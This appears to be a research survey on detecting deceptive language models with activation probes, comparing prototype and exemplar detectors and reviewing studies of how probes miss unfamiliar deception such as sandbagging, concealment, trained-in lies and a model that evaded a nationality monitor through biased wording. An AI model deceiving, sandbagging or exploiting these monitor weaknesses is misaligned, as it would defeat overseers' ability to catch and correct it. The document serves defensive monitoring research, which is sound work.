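| Rare type with several training examples | Misses | Catches | Catches if the type has its own centre | Catches if one direction fits all types | The prototype misses no more of the rare type than of the common one |
| Isolated exception | Misses | Catches close copies | Misses | Fits it, but may miss others like it | Deleting the example doesn't change the exemplar set's verdict on close copies |
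| Unseen type | Catches if it lies along the main direction | Goes by the labels of similar cases | Goes by the nearest centres | Catches if it lies along the learned direction | The exemplar set does best on types left out of training |
| Harmless look-alike | Flags | Clears if similar cases are stored | Clears if they have their own centre | Clears if trained on enough of them | Adding look-alikes to the training data helps the prototype as much as the exemplar set |
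| Extreme case | Catches | Unreliable | Unreliable | Catches | Linear probes' scores fall as lies become more blatant |
| Change of style | Ranks well but needs a new threshold | May match style instead of honesty | May match style instead of honesty | Ranks well but needs a new threshold | The exemplar set ranks rewritten texts best |
| Mislabelled example | Barely changes | Errs on similar cases | Barely changes unless the example gets a centre | Changes if the penalty is weak | One wrong label harms the prototype as much as the exemplar set |

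### Rare types and single examples

The first prediction has the most support from the human experiments, where people who seemed to rely on averages kept misclassifying exceptions. It still has to be tested on activations, because a rare type of deception could lie close enough to the common type for the prototype to catch it.

A single example is harder to use than ten because it may belong to a rare type that will appear again or it may be a one-off, and nobody can tell which. Feldman (2019) argues in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* that when a class contains many rare types, a learner should fit both, since ignoring one-offs means ignoring rare types too. In one numerical example with 50,000 training cases, about 17% were the only case of their type, and a learner that didn't fit them had an error rate about 7 percentage points above the best possible.

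This is a good argument for storing exceptions, but it holds only if, as Feldman states, what a detector learns from one example carries over to other members of the same type. That is likely for nearest neighbours, and Feldman shows that it can also be true of linear classifiers in many dimensions if the types are sufficiently unrelated. It was not true for the bird photographs, where the classifiers fitted the rare cases without getting better at new ones.

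Feldman also measures overall error, whereas a monitor has to keep false alarms very low. Storing one odd deceptive report that is surrounded by many honest ones might cause more false alarms than its detections are worth.

Activation probes can learn something from very few positive examples. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026) trained several kinds of probe to detect spam and dishonest answers. With one to ten positive examples, using many negative examples instead of an equally small number raised the AUROC of the five best probes by 0.045 on spam and 0.055 on honesty. With 50 to 150 positive examples, the extra negatives barely changed the AUROC.

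These results do not settle the first two rows of the table. The positives were scarce, but they weren't an unusual subtype among a hundred ordinary positives. A closer test would train on many blunt lies and one to ten concealments, then report results for concealments separately.

A developer with one example of concealment could also ask a language model to write more. In the spam task, doubling the number of positives this way improved the AUROC by 0.026 on average, about as much as doubling the number of real ones. Multiplying them by ten or twenty made the probes worse, possibly because the probes learned the generating model's style. In an exemplar detector, twenty near-copies would also give one example twenty times the weight without covering much more of the space.

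### Unseen, harmless and extreme cases

Which design better detects a type of deception missing from the training data depends mainly on what that type shares with the types in the data. The lie inside role-play shares the main direction with blunt lies, which favors the mean-difference probe. If an unseen type instead resembled concealments, the exemplar set would have the advantage.

In the table, the linear designs have the advantage here because they ignore many details that could make a new case resemble the wrong examples. Sim and Park (2026) found some evidence for this with harmful requests in *Geometry-Lite*, where class averages held up better than nearest neighbours when the hardest benchmarks were left out of training. But this advantage could disappear if different types of deception have little in common, as Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) argue in *One Probe Won't Catch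 Them All*.

A prototype probe should keep flagging harmless cases that resemble deception, such as role-plays, because a handful of labelled examples barely moves the benign average. An exemplar set can clear these cases as soon as the examples are stored, but it then risks clearing deceptions that closely resemble them. Whether an exemplar set is safer depends partly on how easily someone could disguise a deception as one of the stored harmless cases.

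An extreme case lies further out than the training examples. For example, doubling both coordinates of the lie inside role-play gives (8, −5). Its mean-difference score doubles to 22.9, and its score under $x + y$ rises from 1.5 to 3, so the trained probe now catches it. The nearest stored text is still a benign role-play. Linear probes should do well on cases that are extreme along the probe's direction.

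The exemplar detector with a sensitivity of 1 still classifies the text at (8, −5) as deceptive, but the text's total similarity to all 200 stored texts is about 0.2, too low for the classification to be reliable.

### A change of style

Suppose a new writing style adds the same vector $\delta$ to every activation. Every score from a linear probe with weights $w$ then shifts by $w^\top\delta$. Deceptive and honest texts keep the same ranking, so the AUROC does not change, but the old threshold may flag everything or nothing.

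An exemplar set can do worse on texts in an unusual style if most of the stored examples in that style have the same label. If all the stored texts with internet slang are benign, a deceptive text in slang may be closest to those, so the probe may miss it.

Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026) tested the half of this prediction about linear probes in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*. They used medical statements and probed for correctness instead of deception. They took 500 exam questions, each with a right and a wrong answer, and had a language model rewrite them in four styles: textbook prose, a patient's wording, clinical notes and casual internet language. They trained probes on the textbook versions and tested them on new questions in every style.

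The AUROC of logistic regression fell from 0.775 in the textbook style by an average of 0.095 in the other three styles, and that of the mean-difference probe fell by 0.075. So a change of style does more than shift every score equally, although the probes kept most of their ability to rank examples. The best threshold was much less stable. For one model, it ranged from 0.04 to 1.00 across styles, on a scale from 0 to 1.

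Training logistic regression on a mixture of all four styles recovered 0.061 of the lost AUROC on average, which fits the lesson from the worked example. But the varied data did not produce a better probe overall. Across the four styles, a probe trained only on the patients' wording had an average AUROC of 0.728, compared with 0.729 for the probe trained on the mixture.

The mean-difference probe beat logistic regression by 0.070 on clinical notes, the hardest style. Mishra and colleagues suggest that logistic regression had overfit to textbook prose. They did not test nearest neighbours, so the part of the prediction about exemplar sets remains open.

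### Wrong labels

Random labelling errors should do little harm to a prototype. If someone randomly swaps 10% of the labels in two classes of equal size, the expected deceptive mean becomes $0.9\mu_+ + 0.1\mu_-$ and the expected honest mean becomes $0.9\mu_- + 0.1\mu_+$. Their difference is $0.8(\mu_+ - \mu_-)$, which has the same direction as before, and their midpoint is the same, so the boundary doesn't change apart from sampling error.

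van Rooyen, Menon and Williamson (2015), in *Learning with Symmetric Label Noise*, prove this result and show that it also covers detectors that compare summed similarities. So an exemplar detector is not inherently fragile. It has trouble where it has few examples, because one wrong label there has no correct neighbours to outweigh it.

Trained linear classifiers lack this protection unless they are strongly regularized. In an artificial example from van Rooyen and colleagues, flipping 10% of the labels raised the average error of a margin-based classifier from zero to 15%, while the classifier based on averages still made no errors.

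Labelling errors that run mostly in one direction are a bigger problem for nearest neighbours. Gao, Yang and Zhou (2016), in *On the Resistance of Nearest Neighbor to Random Noisy Labels*, found that the method still classifies most cases correctly and misclassifies only a few because of the errors. Suppose that 60% of the texts in some region are deceptive, but labellers mistake 30% of the deceptive texts for honest ones. Only 42% of the texts in that region are then labelled deceptive, so a majority vote gives the wrong answer. Collecting more examples with the same errors does not help, as *Fast Rates for a kNN Classifier Robust to Unknown Asymmetric Label Noise* (2019) shows more generally.

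Labels for deception may well have this problem, since a concealment is easier to overlook than a blunt lie. *Telling FIBS* estimates that about 1,200 of its 163,016 labels (0.74%) are wrong. That many random errors would matter little, but if most of them were overlooked deceptions of one rare type, an exemplar set could lose its main advantage. In the worked example, relabelling six of the ten concealments as benign is enough to make the exemplar detector miss new concealments at a sensitivity of 1.

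Kantamneni and colleagues randomly flipped up to half of the training labels in their 113 datasets, but they compared only logistic regression and a sparse-autoencoder probe there. Repeating the experiment with mean-difference and nearest-neighbour probes would test the prediction about random errors. Flipping only the labels of one rare subtype would test the more worrying case.

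## How well does a single linear probe detect deception it was not trained on?

A linear probe should catch an unfamiliar type of deception if that type lies along the direction the probe learned. Researchers have tested this repeatedly since 2025, with results ranging from nearly perfect to well below chance. Most used logistic regression and a few used the mean difference, so the results apply to linear boundaries in general, not only to prototypes.

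### Learning from instructions to lie

The best-known positive result comes from Apollo Research, which tests AI models for scheming. In *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) trained logistic regression probes on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, using two training datasets.

In one training set, a system prompt told the model either to be honest or to deceive, and the same factual statement followed in both cases. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, rebuilt the probe at the UK AI Security Institute. They cut the last five words from each statement and trained the probe on the last five tokens of what remained. Those tokens are identical in the honest and deceptive versions, so the probe can learn only from differences the instruction causes in the activations. In the other training set, the model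 role-played simple fictional scenarios, and GPT-4o labelled its answers.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues then tested the probes on more realistic situations. In some, the model traded on an insider tip and hid this from its manager. In others, it deliberately did badly on a safety test, which researchers call sandbagging. The AUROC was between 0.96 and 0.999. At a threshold that flagged 1% of ordinary chat, the probe caught 95% to 99% of the deceptive responses.

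At least part of that second result was overstated. The probe scores a response by averaging its token scores, but Cooney and colleagues found that the released code set the threshold from individual token scores, pooled across all the chat responses. When they set it from the response averages instead, the probe caught 73.2% of deceptive role-play responses, down from 96%. The original threshold must therefore have flagged more than 1% of the chat responses. The correction does not affect the AUROCs.

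The 1% figure also doesn't measure how often the probe flags honest answers to awkward questions. The probe responded far less to everyday requests than to the test scenarios, so its makers suspected that it partly detects text about deception rather than deceptive text. An honest report about an insider trade is a harmless look-alike in the sense of the previous section. A developer who sets the threshold on everyday requests can't know how many such reports the probe will flag.

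### The models' own lies

Liars' Bench (Kretschmar et al., 2025) is a harder test. It contains 72,863 lies and honest answers in seven datasets, all generated on-policy by four open models: Llama-3.3-70B, Qwen2.5-72B, Mistral-Small-3.1-24B and Gemma-3-27B. A response counts as a lie if it contradicts the answer the model consistently gives when nothing induces it to lie.

*The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) summarises the benchmark's results and adds many of its own. The benchmark's main probe learned from contrasting instructions, and its balanced accuracy was near chance on most of the datasets. Balanced accuracy averages the share of lies a detector catches and the share of honest answers it lets through, so guessing scores 0.5. The probe's mean AUROC was 0.68 on Llama's datasets and between 0.53 and 0.57 for the other three models.

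In the hardest dataset, a model denies knowing the answer to a hazardous question, even though it has been shown to know it. The benchmark's probe for Llama reads layer 20 of 80, and its ranking of these cases was mostly backwards, with an AUROC of 0.12. Al Zami and colleagues trained a probe by the same recipe at layer 40 and got 0.936. Yet at the threshold set on everyday requests, the new probe flagged none of the 139 lies. The previous section predicted the same combination of good ranking and missed detections for a change of style.

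Even the ranking is less impressive than it looks, because nearly all of these lies deny knowledge while most of the honest answers claim it. A rule that checks only whether the reply's text denies knowledge reaches an AUROC of 0.916. When Al Zami and colleagues compared only replies that read exactly "I do not know the answer.", the probe's AUROC was 0.779.

Moving the probe from layer 20 to layer 40, the middle layer, raised its mean AUROC across Llama's five datasets from 0.682 to 0.778, but layer 40 was not better for everything. At that layer, the probe tended to score the benchmark's insider-trading lies as less deceptive than honest responses, although the Apollo probe had done well on a similar scenario at layer 22.

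Al Zami and colleagues also trained a separate probe on each of Llama's five datasets and on the contrasting instructions, then tested each probe on the other five sets. The average AUROC was 0.983 on the kind of data a probe was trained on and 0.732 on the rest. Six of the 30 transfer results were below 0.5. On Qwen, transfer averaged 0.559.

An AUROC of 0.732 is of little use for monitoring when false alarms must be rare. Even the instruction-trained probe at layer 40, which had a higher mean AUROC of 0.778, caught only 32% of Llama's lies at a threshold that flagged 1% of each dataset's honest answers.

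### The same datasets in smaller models

In August 2026, an independent test ran three of the Apollo datasets (role-play, insider trading and sandbagging) through five open models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. It used a separate probe for each dataset and model, at the same relative depth as the original. On held-out examples from the dataset a probe was trained on, the mean AUROC was between 0.88 and 0.91, depending on the model. When probes were tested on the other datasets, the mean AUROC over 30 combinations was 0.468. The role-play probes did worst on sandbagging, with AUROCs between 0.157 and 0.273.

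This is consistent with the result for the 70-billion-parameter model. The small models were given answers that the larger model had written, so they generated none of the lies themselves. The formats also differ a great deal, since the role-play answers are free text and the sandbagging answers are multiple choice. Within the sandbagging data, even the smallest model's probe scored at least 0.99, which suggests that it relied on a shortcut.

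The choice of layer may matter too. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, also trained a probe on the role-play data and tested it on sandbagging, using Llama-3.1-8B, one of the same five models. The probe's AUROC was 0.606, against 0.157 in the August test. They read the activations near the middle of the model instead of about a quarter of the way up, but they also rescaled them, so it isn't clear which change helped. The same probe scored 0.874 and 0.706 on two sets of insider-trading responses.

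They then asked whether a better linear probe existed. They described each activation by its position along the 100 directions in which the role-play data varied most, and trained probes on small subsets of these directions. The table gives the AUROC on the two harder tests.

| How the probe was built | Insider-trading reports | Sandbagging |
|---|---|---|
| Role-play data, full activations | 0.706 | 0.606 |
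| Role-play data, 19 directions that a language model judged likely to transfer | 0.881 | 0.662 |
| Role-play data, directions chosen with labels from the test | 0.929 | 0.832 |
| Trained on the test data itself | 0.936 | 0.869 |

The probes in the third row learned their weights from role-play alone but nearly matched probes trained on the target. The role-play data was therefore enough to learn a linear boundary that works, but ordinary training picked a different one. The second row is more realistic, because a developer who faces an unknown type of deception has no test labels with which to choose a probe. It shows a large gain on the insider-trading reports and a small one on sandbagging.

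### Text that the model did not write

A probe can also fail because a person or another model wrote its training examples. *The Impact of Off-Policy Training Data on Probe Generalisation* (Kirch et al., 2026) tested probes for eight behaviours and found that probes perform worse when trained on text the model did not generate. Deception had the largest drop in AUROC when the domain of the data changed.

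*Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2026) shows how much such a mismatch increases false alarms. In its main dataset, DolusChat, an assistant has sensitive facts, such as a leak of the user's personal data, and each example pairs an answer that discloses them with one that hides them. Linear probes trained and tested on pre-written answers of this kind had an AUROC above 0.98 in every model. At a threshold that caught 90% of the deceptive answers, they flagged under 3% of the truthful ones in all models with more than a billion parameters.

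The same kind of probe was then tested on answers that the models had written themselves. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama, at thresholds meant to catch nearly all deception, the probe flagged more than half of the truthful answers as deceptive. Training the probe on the model's own answers brought false alarms back down in the 70-billion-parameter version.

Training on a different dataset similarly made probes less accurate. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained probes on either 1,000 examples of models under pressure to lie or 612 simple true and false statements. Both kinds transferred reasonably well to DolusChat in Llama models, though with more false alarms than a probe trained on DolusChat. In Qwen models, the probe trained on the pressure examples flagged over 30% of truthful answers at a threshold that caught 90% of deceptive ones.

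### When the lying is trained in

In most of these tests, a prompt led the model to deceive. A model might also learn during training to lie without being prompted. Cooney and colleagues built 13 models of this kind from two 27-billion-parameter versions of Qwen. One assumes that the user is female but denies knowing the user's gender. Another deliberately makes mistakes in mathematics, but only when the question is in English.

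They compared these models with ordinary ones that were only prompted to lie about trivia. The table gives median results for two kinds of probe. The follow-up probe reads the activations while the model answers "Did you lie?"

| | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained-in lies | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained-in lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo's instruction-trained probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
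| Follow-up probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |

The Apollo probe could still partly rank lies the tested model had been trained to tell, but at its threshold it was barely better than guessing. A language model that read the tested model's written reasoning did much better, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82. The comparison favours the language model because Cooney and colleagues kept only lies in which the reasoning revealed the hidden belief.

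The Apollo probe also did poorly when a prompt, rather than training, made a model hide the user's gender (balanced accuracy 0.5, AUROC 0.68), so training was not the only cause of the drop. In this kind of lie, the model denies knowing something, as in the hardest part of Liars' Bench, and instruction-trained probes seem to have trouble with such lies however they arise. The follow-up probe did well on the prompted version, scoring 0.85, so its weakness on the trained version probably comes from the training.

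### Where transfer worked

Probes did much better in some tests, mostly when the new deception differed from the old only in its cause. Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, gave Llama-3.1-70B scenarios that either instructed it to deceive or only gave it an incentive to, in which case any deception was spontaneous. A probe trained on spontaneous deception had an AUROC of 0.999 on instructed deception. The best probe trained on instructed deception reached 0.918 on spontaneous deception, compared with 0.981 for a probe trained on spontaneous deception.

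Training on instructed deception and testing on spontaneous deception gives the lower score, but it is more useful because developers can instruct a model to lie whenever they want examples. Luikham suggests that spontaneous deception leaves subtler traces, so a probe that learns to find them also finds the more obvious traces of instructed deception. Distinguishing fabrication, omission and honesty was harder. A classifier trained to do this on instructed examples recognised 99.5% of the honest responses in the spontaneous data, but only 16% of the fabrications and 39% of the omissions.

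*Caught and Corrected* gave the model no instruction to lie. Glover, who founded the company that ran the study, wrote 48 scenarios with colleagues in which a model finds an inconvenient fact and is then asked about it directly. In one, a sales assistant learns that a battery has a defect. A language model graded about 6,900 answers. The detector was the plain mean-difference probe, which is a prototype.

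The mean-difference probe had an AUROC of 0.84, 0.97 and 0.92 on Gemma-3 models with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters, and 0.92 on Llama-3.3-70B. Each figure comes from ranking a scenario's deceptive answers only against honest answers to the same scenario, and the probe had not trained on that scenario. This design rules out several shortcuts. A detector that used only answer length scored between 0.58 and 0.68. More complex probes trained on the same activations did no better than the mean-difference probe.

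This shows that the probe transfers to new scenarios. Other sales scenarios remained in the training data when the battery scenario was held out, so the probe was never tested on an unfamiliar type of deception. Glover also reports that the probe misses flat falsehoods that involve little concealment. Most of the deception in the larger Gemma models was concealment, so falsehoods were the rarer type, which a prototype tends to miss. Glover gives no separate detection rate for falsehoods.

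In *Rift* (2026), a probe trained on a small model's lies about geography separated lies about science and history from honest answers without error. This is one of the least informative results, however, because all the lies followed one template and the probe may have learned that template.

Al Zami and colleagues got good transfer across more varied lies by using averages. They had each model play 25 characters, 12 deceptive and 13 honest, and took the difference between the two groups' average activations. On Llama, this direction had an average AUROC of 0.916, compared with 0.732 for probes trained on one dataset at a time. It also had a higher AUROC than those probes on Mistral and Gemma, but a lower one on Qwen (0.453 compared with 0.559).

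The training data changed along with the method, so this result is not clear evidence for prototypes. Excluding the denials of knowledge, a logistic regression probe trained on all of Llama's other datasets together scored 0.915, about the same as the deceptive-character direction's 0.917. On the same datasets, a direction built from flattering and unflattering characters, none of them deceptive, scored 0.936. The deceptive-character direction may therefore have more to do with how a character talks than with lying. At a 1% false-alarm rate on each dataset's honest answers, it caught 47% of Llama's lies, the best result of any detector in that comparison.

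### Is the flat boundary to blame?

The poor transfer scores here are weaker evidence than they seem that a single flat boundary is the wrong shape for a deception detector.

Yoo and Skapars found linear boundaries that worked on each new dataset, but they chose a separate one for each, so a single boundary might not work on all of them. Al Zami and colleagues came close to testing this. Their probe trained on several datasets at once averaged 0.850 on the dataset left out, compared with 0.732 for probes trained on a single dataset. The probes had the same shape and differed only in their training data.

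More flexible detectors have also failed to transfer. Cooney and colleagues chose among the mean difference, logistic regression and a small neural network for each model, but performance on trained-in lies still collapsed. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, which Anthropic supported, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Gemma-3 models, rather than training probes, to answer correctly when asked whether a transcript contained a lie. Fine-tuning allows far more complicated rules than a flat boundary does.

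Before this training, the models detected lies with an AUROC of about 0.60. Afterwards they reached 0.95 on the types of lie in the training data, but only 0.70 to 0.75 on types left out. Surface similarity predicted transfer better than the researchers' categories of lies did. Training on cases where a model denied being able to draw with text characters helped with cases where it played chess badly on purpose, since in both the model claims to be unable to do something. Training on factual lies did not help with role-play.

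That pattern adds to the worry that an exemplar detector may match style instead of honesty. But none of these studies tested nearest neighbours or an exemplar detector on unfamiliar deception, so they can't show whether either would detect it better than a linear probe.

### Narrow data and doubtful labels

Narrow training data explains more of the results. Probes improved when they were trained on several datasets or on the monitored model's own words. Al Zami and colleagues replaced the contrasting instructions with 3,285 of Llama's own answers, about half of them lies, and the mean AUROC on the five datasets rose by 0.100.

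But variety alone does not guarantee transfer. Hopkins and colleagues saw no improvement on new types of lie when they combined more datasets. When Cooney and colleagues used a more varied set of contrasting instructions, designed to match different types of deception, median balanced accuracy on prompted lies fell from 0.84 to 0.81. Transfer seems to depend on whether the training data contain something close to the deception the probe will be used to detect, and a developer often can't know that in advance.

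Some of the apparent failures may also come from wrong labels. One part of Liars' Bench treats a wrong answer to a hazardous multiple-choice question as a lie if the model answers correctly when the question is phrased harmlessly. Cooney and colleagues had another model check the answer key for Llama's responses. The checker's results differed from the key for 34% of the supposed lies and 13% of the honest answers. If every difference meant a reversed label, a perfect lie detector would have an AUROC of only about 0.77 on this dataset. The checker also makes mistakes, so the true maximum is probably higher.

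Smith and colleagues raise a deeper problem: a label can be wrong even when the facts are right. A prompt may change what the model believes, in which case a statement that contradicts its usual answer is sincere. They also discuss a model that learned to summarise loan applications while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model began describing applicants of certain nationalities more critically, which influenced the decision without alerting the monitor. It may have planned to hide its reasons, or it may have learned to write this way without planning to.

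To distinguish strategic deception from a reflex, Smith and colleagues recommend changing the situation and checking whether the behaviour changes too. A poker player stops bluffing an opponent who can see the cards, whereas an opossum plays dead whenever it feels threatened. Few deception datasets include such a test for each example. Hopkins and colleagues checked their labels with a stronger model that had the full facts of each case, and about a quarter of the labels changed.

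Random labelling errors pull an AUROC towards 0.5, so they can't explain the scores far below it. Consistent errors could lower the AUROC further. If a dataset labels every change of persona as a lie, a probe can learn to detect personas, score almost perfectly on that dataset, and then miss real lies told in the model's usual voice.

### Which models did these tests cover?

Much of this evidence comes from Llama-3.3-70B, which Meta released in December 2024. It scored 14 on the version of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index that Cooney and colleagues used in mid-2026, while Kimi K2.6, the strongest open model they tested, scored 54. When asked about four hidden habits it had never been trained to have, Llama claimed to have them in 17.5% to 20% of answers, compared with at most 2.5% for two newer Qwen models. This makes it a doubtful choice for experiments that require a model to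 have accurate information about its own hidden habits.

The age of the models may not matter much for prompted lies. Across 31 open models, detectors tended to do better on more capable ones. The Apollo probe's balanced accuracy was 0.84 on Llama-3.3-70B, and 0.84 and 0.91 on two of the strongest models, Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5.1. It is unclear whether the trend holds for trained-in lies, because all 13 models tested came from two similar versions of Qwen.

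The leading models of late 2026 are more capable than any of these, and their developers keep the weights private, so outside researchers can't read the models' activations. In 2025, Wang and colleagues found that Apollo-type probes did poorly on one closed model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku.

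## Does deception lie along one direction or in several clusters?

A probe's failure on an unfamiliar kind of deception isn't enough to determine how the kinds are arranged in activation space. They might share a direction that narrow training data obscures, in which case a linear probe with better data would be enough. Or each kind might form its own cluster and have little in common with the others, so that a detector needs a centre or some stored examples for each. The kinds can also form separate clusters and still share a direction, because several clusters can lie on the same side of one flat boundary.

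### How people judge lies

The human concept of a lie has several parts. In 1981 the linguists Linda Coleman and Paul Kay proposed three: the statement is false, the speaker believes it is false, and the speaker means to deceive. They wrote eight short stories, one for each combination of these parts, and asked 71 speakers of American English whether the character had lied. They also asked how sure each person was that others would agree, and combined the two answers into a scale from 1 (very sure it is not a lie) to 7 (very sure it is).

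Adha (2023), in *A Cross-Cultural Investigation of the Conception of Lie*, lists the average ratings of the 67 people whose answers Coleman and Kay kept, next to those of 102 Indonesian speakers who read adapted versions of the stories:

| False | Believed false | Meant to deceive | English | Indonesian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 6.96 | 6.89 |
| No | Yes | Yes | 5.16 | 3.27 |
| Yes | Yes | No | 4.70 | 5.25 |
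| No | Yes | No | 4.61 | 1.63 |
| Yes | No | Yes | 3.66 | 5.05 |
| No | No | Yes | 3.48 | 3.22 |
| Yes | No | No | 2.97 | 4.59 |
| No | No | No | 1.06 | 1.24 |

For English speakers, adding a part always raised the average. Belief added the most, at 2.6 points on average, while intent added 1.5 and actual falsity 1.0. Starting at 1.6 and adding these amounts for whichever parts are present gives all eight English averages to within about half a point. A linear probe also adds up weighted features, so people can judge lies by degree without having a separate cluster for each kind.

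The averages hide some disagreement, though. A rating near 4 could mean that everyone was unsure, or that half were certain it was a lie and half were certain it wasn't. Each combination also had only one story, so other details of that story may have affected its rating.

Indonesian speakers weighted the parts very differently, with falsity adding 3.1 points and belief only 0.7. In the story where they differed most from English speakers, an employee who wants to watch a football match tells his boss that he is ill, and then turns out to have food poisoning (Adha 2020, *Indonesians do not believe in lying*). Two careful labellers could disagree about a case like this, and probes trained on each one's labels would learn different directions.

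In another story, a man asks his girlfriend whether she has seen her ex-boyfriend that week. She met the ex the night before, but she answers only that he has been ill for two weeks, which is true. Neither group was sure that this was a lie, although it is clearly deceptive. The coding agent's concealments have the same structure, so a probe that learned only the ordinary concept of a lie might score them near the middle.

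### A second direction for the word "not"

Researchers studying truth probes encountered a simpler version of the problem. Levinstein and Herrmann found that probes trained on affirmative statements, such as "Paris is in France", failed on negated ones, such as "Paris is not in Spain". In 2024 Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler attributed this failure to a two-dimensional truth subspace, meaning that truth affects activations along two directions.

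In simplified form, suppose the average true affirmative statement differs from the average false one by $g+p$, and for negated statements the difference is $g-p$. The vector $g$ is the general part, and $p$ is a part at right angles to it that reverses with negation. A mean-difference probe trained on affirmative statements has the direction $g+p$. On negated statements, the gap between its average scores for true and false is

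$$(g+p)^\top(g-p) = \|g\|^2 - \|p\|^2$$

If $p$ is as long as $g$, the gap is zero and the probe does no better than chance. If $p$ is longer, the probe ranks negated statements in the wrong order. But a probe trained on equal numbers of both kinds works on both, because the two $p$ terms cancel and leave the direction $g$.

So a probe can fail to transfer even when a single direction works for both kinds. The number of directions that truth affects can also differ from the number a detector needs. In this example, truth affects two directions and a detector needs one. *From Directions to Cones* (2025) found further directions, at right angles to the mean difference, that also changed models' judgements of what is true. The paper notes that this does not prove the representation is nonlinear.

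### Five kinds of truth and two harder kinds of lie

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, used much more varied data in their tests, mainly on Llama-3.3-70B. The data included true and false statements of five types: definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical. They also used three existing deception datasets (on insider trading, sandbagging and role-play) and two new kinds of lie.

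For **sycophantic lying**, the researchers asked the model a science question, then asked it again as a user who claimed to be an expert and named a different answer. They counted a switch to the user's answer as a lie. In the control, the question and the user's biography were the same, but the user named the model's original answer. The model switched on 8.5% of questions, and less often when it had been confident. Some switches may therefore have been changes of belief in response to an expert's opinion, although the researchers tried to filter out such cases.

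In **expectation-inverted lying**, the model is prompted to pretend to be a dishonest person making statements about the world. The user then expects false statements, so the researchers labelled the true ones as lies.

Every probe had an AUROC above 0.95 on the kind of data it was trained on. Probes trained on any one of the five types of truth transferred well to the other four, but had an AUROC of only about 0.55 on the two new kinds of lie. The expectation-inverted probe scored about 0.28 on the five types of truth, which makes sense because its training dataset reverses the usual labels for true and false statements.

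The researchers then trained one probe on all ten datasets. On each dataset, it did about as well as the best probe trained on a single dataset. They concluded that a general direction exists and that training on one dataset fails to find it.

### What a joint probe can show

A joint probe could work on all ten datasets even if the types of deception had nothing in common. Suppose that for type $i$, the deceptive average differs from the honest average by $g+s_i$, where $g$ is the same for every type and $s_i$ is specific to one. Suppose also that all these vectors are at right angles to each other and that activations vary equally in every direction. A mean-difference probe trained on $k$ types equally then has the direction

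$$w = g + \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} s_i$$

When the types share nothing, $g$ is zero, but $w$ still contains part of each $s_i$, so it ranks every type in the training data better than chance. The table assumes that each type's averages are four standard deviations apart. "Half shared" means that $g$ and $s_i$ have the same length.

| | Types in training | AUROC on those types | AUROC on a new type |
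|---|---|---|---|
| All shared | 1 or 10 | 0.998 | 0.998 |
| Half shared | 1 | 0.998 | 0.92 |
| Half shared | 10 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Nothing shared | 1 | 0.998 | 0.50 |
| Nothing shared | 10 | 0.81 | 0.50 |

If the averages were eight standard deviations apart instead of four, and the types of deception shared no direction, the joint probe would reach 0.96 on its ten training types but still do no better than chance on an eleventh. So high scores on every training type show that one direction is enough for those types, but not that the model has a general signal for dishonesty.

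Ying and colleagues similarly suggest that the general direction may be a sum of specific ones. They also warn that even broadly trained probes may miss new kinds of deception. Leaving a whole type out of training is a better test of whether the types share anything. When Al Zami and colleagues did this with the Liars' Bench data, probes trained on several datasets did better than probes trained on one, but not as well as probes trained on the target dataset. That looks more like the "half shared" rows than either extreme, though datasets can also share formats, which would have the same effect.

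### How similar are two probes?

The cosine of the angle between two types' directions is a common measure of how much they share. It is 1 if the directions point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Luikham found a cosine of 0.52 between the directions for spontaneous and instructed fabrication, and 0.44 for omission. Chance would give about 0.01. In the simple model above, a cosine of 0.5 corresponds to "half shared".

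But those directions came from the model's responses. Directions taken from the last token of the prompt worked best for steering the model, even though they were nearly at right angles to each other, with cosines of 0.05 or less at the layer Luikham reports. When the model answered spontaneous prompts, subtracting the instructed omission direction cut its average omission score from 50 to 17 out of 100, and subtracting the spontaneous direction cut it to 14. So two directions with a low cosine can have much the same effect.

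Cosines can also make probes look less alike than they are. In the data of Ying and colleagues, the cosine between most pairs of probes was close to zero, including some pairs that transferred almost perfectly. A probe can give large weights to numbers that hardly vary, and these weights affect the cosine but not the ranking of cases. The researchers corrected for this with a version that uses the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ of the test data:

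$$\cos_\Sigma(w_A,w_B) = \frac{w_A^\top\Sigma\, w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^\top\Sigma\, w_A}\,\sqrt{w_B^\top\Sigma\, w_B}}$$

Two probes with weights $(1, 3)$ and $(1, -3)$ have an ordinary cosine of −0.8, so they seem nearly opposed. If their two inputs vary independently, the first with a variance of 100 and the second with a variance of 0.1, the variance-weighted cosine is 0.98.

Across pairs of datasets, the weighted version accounted for 98% of the variation in transfer AUROC ($R^2 = 0.98$), compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine.

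The formula is exactly the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data, which makes the result less surprising. If one probe ranks a dataset almost perfectly and another gives closely correlated scores, the second will rank it well too. Computing the formula requires data from the new kind of deception and a probe trained on that data, so a developer can't use it to predict whether a probe will catch an unforeseen kind. The result does show that a low ordinary cosine between two probes is poor evidence for separate types of deception.

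### Removing one kind of truth at a time

Ying and colleagues also deleted information about truth from the activations and checked which probes still worked. In one experiment, they trained a probe on all the datasets, removed its direction from every activation, trained another on what was left, and repeated this several times. The first probe was 85% to 100% accurate on every dataset. Unlike AUROC, accuracy depends on a threshold, so this is better evidence than a high AUROC that the datasets can share a boundary.

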